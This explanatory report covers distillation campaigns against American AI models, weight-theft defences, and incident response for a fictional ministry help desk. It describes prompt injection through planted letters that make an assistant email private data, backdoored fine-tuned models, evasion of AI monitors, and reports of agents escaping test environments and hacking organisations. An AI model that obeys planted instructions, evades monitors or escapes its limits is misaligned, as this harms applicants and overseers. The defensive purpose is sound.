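Stealing a model's abilities and stealing its weights overlap slightly. In 2024 researchers recovered one layer of weights from two small OpenAI models through the public interface, for less than $20. OpenAI then restricted the features the researchers had used, and nobody has publicly recovered a whole large model this way.

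### How distillation works

Developers often distil their own large models to make smaller, cheaper ones. They collect the large model's answers to many prompts, then fine-tune the small model to predict those answers. For a prompt *x* and an answer with tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, training reduces

−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁),

where *p* is the probability that the small model gives to the large model's next token. This is the logarithm of perplexity, so the small model improves as the large one's answers surprise it less.

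A model's reasoning is more useful for copying it than its final answers are, because the reasoning shows the steps a copy would have to learn. Developers therefore try to hide it. Anthropic has shown users only summaries of its models' reasoning by default since Claude Opus 4, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). With Fable 5, a smaller model also paraphrases much of what the main model writes between tool calls.

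Anthropic tested these measures by training models on the resulting transcripts. The models gained clearly less ability in coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic's risk report describes the measures as "not yet highly robust" against someone trying to get around them.

Distillers do try to extract Claude's raw reasoning. One lab sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different extraction technique, and then used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Claude returns references in place of its raw reasoning, but Moonshot AI and DeepSeek found a way to turn them back into the full text.

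### The campaigns against American models

In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (Lee, 2026, *Inference-Layer Security*). The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, few enough that many could pass for busy customers. According to Lawfare, Google reported an attack on Gemini that involved 100,000 queries.

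In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy.

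The companies reach these models partly through "transfer stations", a grey market of proxy services that forward requests and hide their origin. Anthropic describes proxy operators opening thousands of accounts with false identities, stolen card numbers and stolen keys. Some operators also save their users' conversations and sell them to AI labs. If a developer blocks one route, the distillers' software automatically switches to another.

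The agencies' signs of a campaign, as listed in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, concern the pattern of use rather than the content of any one question. They include:

- activity around the clock with no idle periods
- new subscriptions that reach their maximum usage almost at once
- an unusual balance between subscription use and use through programs
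- groups of accounts that act together
- sudden changes in identifying details.

In the same month, Anthropic published newer counts. The last column of the table divides each total by the length of the period.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
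| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it yields roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and makes a model measurably better at risky tasks. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. At that rate, it would pass 10,000 in about five minutes, so a ban a day later would come far too late to keep it below the transcript threshold.

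Some of the traffic came from people who didn't know they were using Claude. Anthropic found that Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as its own Kimi model's. DeepSeek did the same with some requests, including one batch that exposed working passwords for a Russian government database. If the ministry rented a cheap model from a company that did this, applicants' letters could end up with a developer the ministry had never dealt with, and in someone's training data.

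### Hacking, or a breach of terms?

The accusations are more convincing about the volume of copying than about its exact effects. Anthropic can count requests on its own service, but has to infer who is behind a proxy and what they did with the answers. The agencies also list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, eight months after R1. DeepSeek might have used it to train later versions of V3, but that would still fall outside the stated dates.

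DeepSeek had already denied part of the charge during peer review of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. Its researchers said that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but accepted that the web pages used to train R1's underlying model contained AI-written text. A commentator quoted in ASIS's *Distillation AI Systems* said that such accusations shape American policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

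Distillation need not involve a break-in, because the model answers valid requests as its developer built it to. Beijing's usual reply, that China opposes hacking, would therefore not settle this dispute. The agencies describe the conduct as a breach of the developers' terms of use, and TechRadar's *FBI, NSA warn Chinese AI companies like DeepSeek and Alibaba* notes that distillation is not illegal in itself. American companies have also done it to each other. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

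The means of access can still be criminal. Paying with a stolen card is fraud, and using a stolen key harms the customer who owns it, whatever the thief does with the answers. It therefore makes sense to separate the copying, which is mainly a dispute between companies, from the fraud that often makes it possible.

The agencies write that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", but TechRadar points out that they did not say Beijing had approved them. A government can know what its companies are doing without ordering it, paying for it or receiving the results. On this evidence, companies ran the campaigns and the state may have chosen not to stop them, unlike the operations of the state-backed groups described earlier.

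### The cost of altering answers

US security agencies advise developers to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect malicious distillation. A developer could limit the depth of the reasoning, vary the style or reach a correct answer by a different route. It could also move the account to a weaker model without telling the user. According to *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026), these secret changes are meant for requests that the developer is highly confident are malicious.

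Secretly giving distillers worse answers has an advantage over banning them. When Anthropic banned one pool of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another. A distiller who doesn't notice the worse answers may spend weeks training on poor data. But the agencies report that distillers check the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures, so the deception may not last.

Honest customers suffer when a developer mistakes them for distillers. Suppose 100 of a developer's 100,000 customers are distillers, and its detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The detector would flag 90 distillers and 999 honest customers.

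The developer might not know how often it was wrong. Lee trained a detector on simulated accounts and scored it with a measure that approaches 1 when a detector finds most attackers with few false alarms. It scored 0.993 against the accounts' true identities, but 0.313 against the incomplete and mistaken labels that a real security team would have. Because the accounts were simulated, the exact scores matter less than the gap between them. Lee also warns that a genuine researcher can look like a distiller. Secret changes make the gap harder to close, since customers who don't know they were flagged can't complain.

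The ministry could easily trigger such a detector. Before each update, a contractor might test the help desk overnight with 10,000 questions from a new account. If the provider then weakened the answers without telling the ministry, officials could reject a good model, or approve one that gave applicants worse advice afterwards. The regular comparison of answers that the ministry needs to detect tampered weights would also falsely suggest tampering. The agencies recommend telling safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, but that would not help an ordinary customer.

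Anthropic tried hidden alterations and abandoned them three months before the agencies gave their advice. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that Fable 5's original safeguards could degrade answers to suspected distillers without notice. After a backlash from researchers, Anthropic announced in June that it would instead visibly redirect flagged requests to the older Opus 4.8. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* had called the safeguards on AI development the damaging part of the launch, but accepted filters that notify users when triggered.

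A visible switch is the better default when a developer only suspects a customer of distillation. It shows a distiller which requests failed, but it also lets an honest customer appeal or use another provider. Strong safeguards can also work without deception. Anthropic saw Z.AI give up on copying Fable's hacking abilities and turn to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, whose safeguards Z.AI's staff considered weaker. Fable was protected, but Z.AI's efforts shifted to other models, which supports the agencies' advice that developers share what they learn about campaigns.

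### RAND's five security levels

Blocking distillation also makes the weights more attractive to steal, as Anthropic acknowledges in its August risk report. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues, provides the usual scale for judging how well a developer protects its weights. Each level describes the strongest attacker the developer should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources of such an attacker |
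|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

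On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. A Reuters story in Daily Sabah attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter and says Reuters could not verify them. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, agreed on the record that neither was fully at level 3.

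Anthropic replied that countering advanced state-backed attackers needs more investment and cooperation with government. OpenAI said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

Anthropic's own risk report makes its rating believable. Anthropic's protections for weights are meant to stop criminals, activists, corporate spies and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic writes that no leading developer currently meets the higher standard of protecting against those last two groups. It has little reason to understate its own defences, so this admission is better evidence than two anonymous sources. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI, whose systems Anthropic cannot inspect.

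In May 2025, Anthropic described its new measures as protection against non-state attackers. It has kept roughly the same target since, while its models have become much more valuable. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi objects that this target is not good enough now that Anthropic has an internal model more capable than Mythos 5.

A weak defence does not mean that a theft has happened. The Israeli news site Ynet notes that the Financial Times offered no evidence that Chinese hackers had taken either company's models. The closest public claim is in TIME's *Exclusive Report* from April 2025. Two consultants at Gladstone AI said they had learned that someone stole intellectual property in an attack on a top American technology company's AI data centre. They did not identify the company, and the stolen material may not have included weights.

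The confirmed leaks of weights involved people the developers had trusted with them. In 2023, Meta's first LLaMA model appeared online about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024, Mistral's chief executive said an employee of one of the company's customers had leaked an older model.

### Keeping the weights in

When fewer people and programs can read the weights, a thief has fewer logins to steal. If each of 1,000 accounts has an independent 0.1% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that at least one is stolen is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. With 50 accounts, it is about 5%. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes cutting the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights.

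With two-person approval, one stolen login should no longer be enough to steal a model. In the design that Anthropic recommends, nobody has permanent access to critical systems. An employee has to ask a colleague for access and give a reason, and the access lasts only for a limited time. This also makes theft harder for an insider acting alone. It does little against two insiders who cooperate, or against an intruder who takes over the software that grants approval.

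Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the secure systems that hold its models' weights, which slows theft because the weights are so large. If a model takes up *S* bytes and the limit is *r* bits per second, copying it out takes 8*S*/*r* seconds. A model with a trillion weights would take up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight. A thief could compress it to 4 bits per weight, usually with some loss of quality, and then have to move only half a terabyte.

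| Outbound limit | Time for 2 terabytes | Time for 0.5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 19 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |

A low limit on outgoing data need not slow the service, because text uses little bandwidth. A data centre that produces a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends out only 32 megabits of text per second. A thief who hid the stolen data in 1% of that traffic would need about 580 days to copy the full model, or 145 days for the compressed one.

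The limit only gives defenders more time to catch a theft before it finishes. The UNC6508 hackers went unnoticed for long enough to complete any transfer in the table. The developer also has to count the combined traffic from every network exit at every site that holds a copy of the weights, since ten routes at 10 megabits per second carry as much data as one at 100. These measures don't stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building on a small drive.

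Confidential computing protects a model's weights from someone who controls the machine or its storage. The weights stay encrypted on disk and in transit. A separate server releases the key only after the processor proves it is running approved software, and the processor then decrypts the weights only inside a protected area. In 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat several versions of this protection with cheap equipment, so data centres still need guards and locks. Confidential computing also can't stop approved software from leaking the weights if an attacker has tampered with that software.

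Isolation means removing as many outside connections as possible. Anthropic now blocks all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. OpenAI adopted a similar rule and kept much of its technology on computers cut off from the internet, according to Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian summary of a July 2025 Financial Times report. OpenAI also restricted which employees could discuss new algorithms. A developer can isolate an internal research model almost completely, but a model that serves the public has to run on machines that answer outsiders' requests.

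These measures don't protect a model's abilities from someone who gets an unauthorised login to the service. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to Mythos Preview, which worked for about two weeks. Anthropic closed the route within hours of learning about it and found that nobody had reached the weights. But anyone with the key could have saved answers from a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and thezvi considers distillation the most worrying possible use of that access.

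### Why stronger security slows research

Researchers copy the weights between clusters, fine-tune variants and study the model's internals, so restricting access to the weights slows much of their work. If 500 researchers each lost half an hour a day waiting for approvals, the developer would lose 250 working hours a day, equal to about 31 full-time staff. Isolated machines can't download new software directly, so someone has to check and import each component. AI agents that run experiments also become less useful when they can't reach the systems they need.

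Anthropic's recent changes give some idea of how much staff and time better security takes. In spring 2026 it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Some researchers also left their usual work to help. In December a spokesperson said that Anthropic had postponed its next model's training by at least six weeks, transferred dozens of employees to security and tightened restrictions on its development computers.

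Levels 4 and 5 would take longer, because they also depend on buildings and suppliers. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) argues that secure data centres and protected supply chains take years to build, while models improve within months. Edouard Harris, one of the Gladstone consultants, warned that some data centres may be impossible to upgrade enough. If a developer waits to add these protections until it has a model that a state would try its hardest to steal, it will probably be too late.

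A company that slows down alone also risks losing customers to rivals that don't. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said that AI developers could do much more and "should frankly be required" to. If they all had to meet the same requirement, careful companies would be at less of a disadvantage, at least against American rivals. Rosen also wants the government to share classified threat assessments and expertise, since no company can learn by itself what a foreign intelligence service is planning.

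## How do operators find an attack, contain it and recover?

An operator usually finds an attack through a side effect, such as an email to an unknown address or an unexplained bill, because the AI service keeps running. To contain the attack, the operator revokes the assistant's permissions and replaces its keys. Recovery can take a day if clean copies exist, but it can take much longer if the attacker may have altered the model.

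### Why a failing service looks healthy

Ordinary security monitoring watches networks, machines and logins, which may show nothing odd during an attack on an AI service. When the help desk follows instructions in a planted letter, the chat page still loads, the search index responds and the email tool reports a successful delivery. Participants in a NIST workshop in May 2026 warned that this monitoring can miss prompt injections and changes in a model's behaviour, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

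A wrong answer is also weak evidence of an attack, because models make mistakes even when no one is attacking them. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists the obstacles, based on three workshops and 87 papers. A model may answer the same question differently each time. Operators often have no correct answers to compare with and no agreed definition of normal performance, and their logs are spread across separate systems.

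Suppose 5% of the help desk's 300 daily answers are wrong on an ordinary day. The count would average 15, but chance would move it between about 8 and 22, so a poisoned document that added three wrong answers a day would not stand out. Over 30 days, ordinary mistakes would total roughly 410–490. The 90 added by the document would be noticeable over that period, but only if officials had checked all 9,000 answers.

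Even AI developers can take months to notice harm. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by an executive of the security firm Mitiga, cites a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police in July 2026 and that nobody detected for 72 days.

### What to record

The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from CoSAI, a coalition that develops AI security guidance, recommends logging each request's time, account, prompt, answer, model version, token count, response time, retrieved documents and tool calls. A shared identifier should link these records so an investigator can trace a question from the chat page to the email it caused. The table applies this advice to the help desk.

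| Layer | What to record | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat page | Questions, answers, accounts | Repeated jailbreak attempts; personal details in an answer | Whether a fluent answer is true |
| Gateway | Calls, tokens and cost for each key | A stolen key, a flood or mass copying | One harmful request of normal size |
| Inference server | Delay, memory use, model version | Overload; an unapproved model | A backdoor in the approved model |
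| Retrieval store | Passages behind each answer, and who added them | Which letter came before a bad answer, and who else received it | Whether a passage is false |
| Email tool | Recipient, text, time, approval | A message to an unexpected address | A false rule sent to the right applicant |
| Memory | Each entry, its author and its later uses | One user's entry affecting other people | Which plausible entries are false |
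| Model | Answers to a fixed set of questions | A broad change in behaviour | A backdoor whose trigger is not in the set |
| Machines and network | Logins, updates, outbound connections | An intruder or a malicious update | Harm through permitted channels |

Usage is probably the easiest signal to monitor, because providers already bill by the token. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that Google's incident responders handled cases in 2026 in which thieves with access to a victim's cloud account ran up charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and up to $1 million in total. A rate of $100,000 a day is about $69 a minute, more than the help desk normally spends on replies in a week.

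An attacker who controls the assistant may also control what it reports. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) therefore advises organisations to send logs to a separate system and protect them from tampering. The Mitiga executive says the best record of an agent's action comes from the system that received it. For example, the mail server's log shows where each email went, even if the assistant reported something different.

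Full logs also give thieves a second store of private letters. Participants in the NIST workshop saw a conflict between keeping prompts as evidence and protecting the sensitive information in them, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The ministry could delete the logged text after a few months but keep the times, accounts, document numbers and email recipients for two years. With those records, officials could still trace which letters had influenced which answers, even after an intrusion as long as UNC6508's.

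### From an odd email to a restored service

In this invented example, the ministry still lets the assistant email anyone, and a planted letter has been in the index for three weeks.

At 9:10 on a Tuesday, the mail server raises an alarm because the assistant has emailed an address that doesn't belong to any applicant. The duty officer opens the message at 9:20 and finds someone's income details in it.

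At 9:25 she turns off the email tool and the assistant's access to letters. The chat page keeps answering from published guidance. The ministry has authorised her to do this without asking permission. CISA recommends that organisations name in advance who may carry out containment steps they have already approved and tested. For taking a whole model offline, CoSAI suggests that an incident commander be accountable, an engineer carry it out and lawyers give advice. Waiting for lawyers before pausing one tool could expose more applicants' private information.

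Disconnecting one machine might not have worked, because an agent can act through any service that accepts its login. In a talk abstract published by NIST (2026), Kyriakos Lambros of the security firm Zenity argues that containment has to limit what an agent is authorised to do rather than which part of the network it can reach.

By 10:30, engineers have copied the logs, the index, the system prompt and the model's exact outputs. CoSAI advises making such copies before containment. The duty officer was right to turn off the tool first, since doing so erases nothing and more emails might have gone out if she had waited.

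The engineers then cancel the assistant's keys to the mail system, the index and the gateway all at once, to avoid Aqua's mistake of replacing keys gradually. They also change any password that appears in a document the assistant could read.

By 1 p.m. the team knows how far the attack spread. The index returned the letter for 40 questions, and the assistant sent three emails to the attacker. A search for similar wording finds two more planted letters. The ministry has to tell the three applicants and probably a regulator. The EU's data-protection law, for example, normally allows 72 hours to notify the regulator.

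That afternoon, the engineers rebuild the index from a copy made before the first planted letter arrived. They add back the genuine letters received since then and delete any saved summaries or memories based on the planted ones. They then repeat the 40 questions to check that no planted passage comes back.

The clean backup copy has to be somewhere the intruder can't reach. The FBI has described a compromise of the backup service ConnectWise Cloud Backup that opened more than 2,250 customers' environments to attackers, according to the Japanese news report *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX ログで分かる攻撃の特徴と痕跡* from @IT.

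On Wednesday morning, the team replays the letter against an isolated copy of the repaired service. The assistant can now only draft replies to the applicant who asked, so the message can't reach anyone else. A senior official approves the restart in writing, and the team watches the service more closely for the next few weeks.

### Can the team still trust the model?

The letter explains the email, but it might have worked only because it contained the trigger for a backdoor. Before the restart, the engineers therefore repeat the original question many times with invented applicants. If the letter succeeds in 5% of runs, they need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. They then change one thing at a time:

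- They remove the letter. If the model still requests the email, the cause may be a memory entry, a tool description or the weights.
- They reword the letter's instruction. An ordinary injection will often still work, but a backdoor tied to an exact string usually won't.
- They swap in the developer's original model. If only the contractor's fine-tuned version obeys the letter, they should suspect the fine-tuning data.

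None of these tests is conclusive. A backdoor can respond to a company's name, which would remain after rewording, and harmless fine-tuning can make a model easier to fool. But if the original model follows the letter's instructions about as often, and the weights and chat template match their recorded fingerprints, the team can reasonably conclude that the letter caused the problem and keep the model.

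A ministry that rents its model can't check the weights itself. Participants in the NIST workshop recommended contracts that cover audit rights, notice of incidents and access to evidence. Without these terms, the provider could refuse to help during an emergency.

### Rolling back, retraining or replacing a model

A model poisoned in training is harder to repair than infected software. An engineer can usually repair infected software by finding the altered file, replacing it with the publisher's original and fixing the flaw that let the attacker in. The publisher's original of a poisoned model contains the poison too, and nobody can reliably find and delete the responsible weights without affecting other behaviour. A team that doesn't know the trigger also can't confirm that a repair worked.

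| Option | When it works | Likely time for the help desk | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back to an earlier version | The ministry or provider kept a version from before the poisoning | Hours | The poison may be older than anyone thinks |
| Retrain from a clean version | The contractor can identify and remove the bad examples | Days or weeks | Some poison stays in the data |
| Replace with another developer's model | A suitable model is available | Hours if already tested, otherwise weeks | It may have trained on the same poisoned web pages |

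Rolling back is the best first step when the ministry suspects that its last round of fine-tuning was poisoned, because it restores the service quickly and gives the contractor time to investigate. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends keeping versions of training data and having plans to roll back both data and models. If the poison entered during pre-training, only the developer can retrain the model, so the ministry will probably have to replace it.

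Operators have to retrain from a clean version of the model. Training the poisoned model on more clean examples is not enough, because a backdoor can survive this, as the one planted by Hu and colleagues did.

CoSAI suggests using material from incidents in later training. US agencies are more cautious about incidents that happen during training, and advise developers to avoid recovery methods that reinforce the bad behaviour or make it harder to detect. That caution also makes sense for the ministry until it knows the cause.

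### The US practices of October 2026

The agencies' advice comes from ten voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations in the summer of 2026.

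The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test agents. They deal with "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's limits and that neither the operator nor an attacker told it to take. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that actions caused by a prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor count as instructed. The help desk's email would therefore not be a control incident, but much of the advice still fits. It asks operators to:

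- limit each agent's access and keep it away from its own monitors and logs
- plant "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm when an agent reaches somewhere it shouldn't
- preserve tamper-resistant records, including actions that the controls rejected
- stop the affected agents, pause similar ones and cancel any credentials they reached
- rebuild from verified copies, then replay the incident to check that the new controls would have caught it
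- notify outsiders whose systems the agent compromised.

The agencies also want operators to decide in advance when a monitor's failure or tampering with it should lead them to shut agents down, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. At the help desk, the email tool would then stop if an attacker disabled the mail server's alarm.

The practices warn against relying only on AI to monitor AI. A monitoring model has to read the suspicious text, so a planted letter could contain instructions for it too. They recommend having people verify key facts and using models from a different family for cross-checks. But Chris Painter, the president of the AI evaluator METR, told Congress that leading companies rely almost entirely on AI monitors in their test environments because there is too much data for people to read.

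The Mitiga executive objects that the practices neglect organisations hacked by escaped agents and leave logins and permissions off the list of things to monitor. His firm sells security services, but his second objection is sound because a deployed agent acts through its logins. Participants in the NIST workshop also called for better control of agents' credentials.

The practices have no legal force, though the lawyers writing in National Law Review expect them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. NIST plans to update its main incident-response guide to cover AI but has set no deadline.

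### What people can decide when an intrusion takes minutes

CISA's alert of 30 November 2026 is about attackers who use AI agents, with tools such as Artex, to break into ordinary systems. CISA had responded to numerous incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations, but did not say how many, as MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* notes. CISA says the tools increase the speed and scale of intrusions but do not change attackers' methods or the vulnerabilities they target. Its advice is therefore mostly familiar, including prompt patching, phishing-resistant logins, least privilege and fewer systems on the public internet.

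In one campaign that Google tracked, intruders usually took about four hours to get from the first stolen account to deep access, and 15 minutes in the fastest case, according to @IT. Artex produced 27 log entries in 23 seconds while checking what an account could do in Amazon's cloud. Both figures cover access, not data theft. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* mentions intrusions that reach data theft within minutes, but does not describe a case.

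A team could do much more with four hours at midday than at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. Florian Roth of the security firm Nextron Systems points out that an alert can arrive in seconds, while the decision to take a system offline still takes an hour. If a theft took 15 minutes, that decision would come 45 minutes after it was over.

People therefore have to make the urgent decisions beforehand. Software can pause one tool or cancel one key as soon as an alarm sounds, because an official can quickly reverse a mistaken step. If a false alarm paused the help desk's email for half an hour every week, the ministry would lose 26 hours of email a year, which is reasonable if the pauses stop a leak. An attacker could also set off the alarm on purpose to keep the tool switched off, so somebody should investigate repeated pauses.

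A person should approve any action that would do more damage if it were a mistake, such as shutting down the whole assistant, wiping its memory or restarting it after an attack. Japan AISI warns that operators who can't see how far an AI incident has spread may suspend far more than they need to. They are less likely to do so if they have a separate switch for each tool and logs that show which tools the attacker used.

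Speed also makes today's attacks easier to detect, because employees rarely produce log entries as fast as 27 in 23 seconds. Google expects attackers to become stealthier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. But attackers who slow down to look human give people more time to respond.

### Testing the service before attackers do

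The ministry should test a copy of the help desk that contains only invented applicants and can send email only to a test address. Testers could plant a letter with a harmless instruction, add a false rule to the index, submit misleading ratings, send very long questions and use a key they have reported stolen. They should revise and retry the attacks that fail.

For each attack, operators should record whether it worked, how long it took someone to notice, how long the pause took and whether the clean copy restored properly. A team that catches a successful attack in two minutes may be better protected than one that blocks 99% of attempts but never notices the rest.

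Staff need practice as well. CoSAI recommends quarterly discussion exercises, along with technical drills. In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in trouble. Even a small ministry can spare an hour four times a year. Its first exercise could identify who can turn off the email tool at 3 a.m. and have that person do it.

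### What to do first on a small budget

A small operator should start with cheap measures that work even when nobody recognises the attack, giving priority to the ways attackers are known to have got in. For the help desk, that suggests this order:

1. Protect logins, keys and software. The documented intrusions mostly relied on stolen credentials, malicious updates or exposed servers. Phishing-resistant logins, a separate key for each service, fixed software versions and private servers cost mainly staff time.
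2. Narrow the assistant's permissions, and remove tools that people rarely need. The same limits reduce the harm from a planted letter, a backdoor or an honest mistake. @IT reports that some Artex operations failed because the account they used lacked permission. This comes second because it doesn't protect the gateway's keys.
3. Limit replies, emails and spending. In one Artex intrusion, the attackers used a business application's own notification feature to email more than 1,300 employees. A limit of 50 messages an hour would have stopped most of those emails, and takes little time to set up.
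4. Give named people the power to switch off each tool, and keep a manual fallback. This needs rehearsal but no new technology.
5. Keep logs and clean copies under a separate login. They don't prevent an attack, but without them the ministry can't tell whom it harmed or restore the index with confidence.
6. Test the service every quarter. Testing comes after the first five because, without them, it would mostly reveal that they were missing.
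7. Add filters for prompt injection. The ministry should use any that its provider includes, but building its own would be expensive, and attackers who adapt have beaten many of them.

Scanning the model for backdoors comes last, because current tools are unlikely to find an unknown trigger and the developer is better placed to look. The ministry would do better to spend the money on testing a second provider's model, which it could switch to if it stopped trusting the first.
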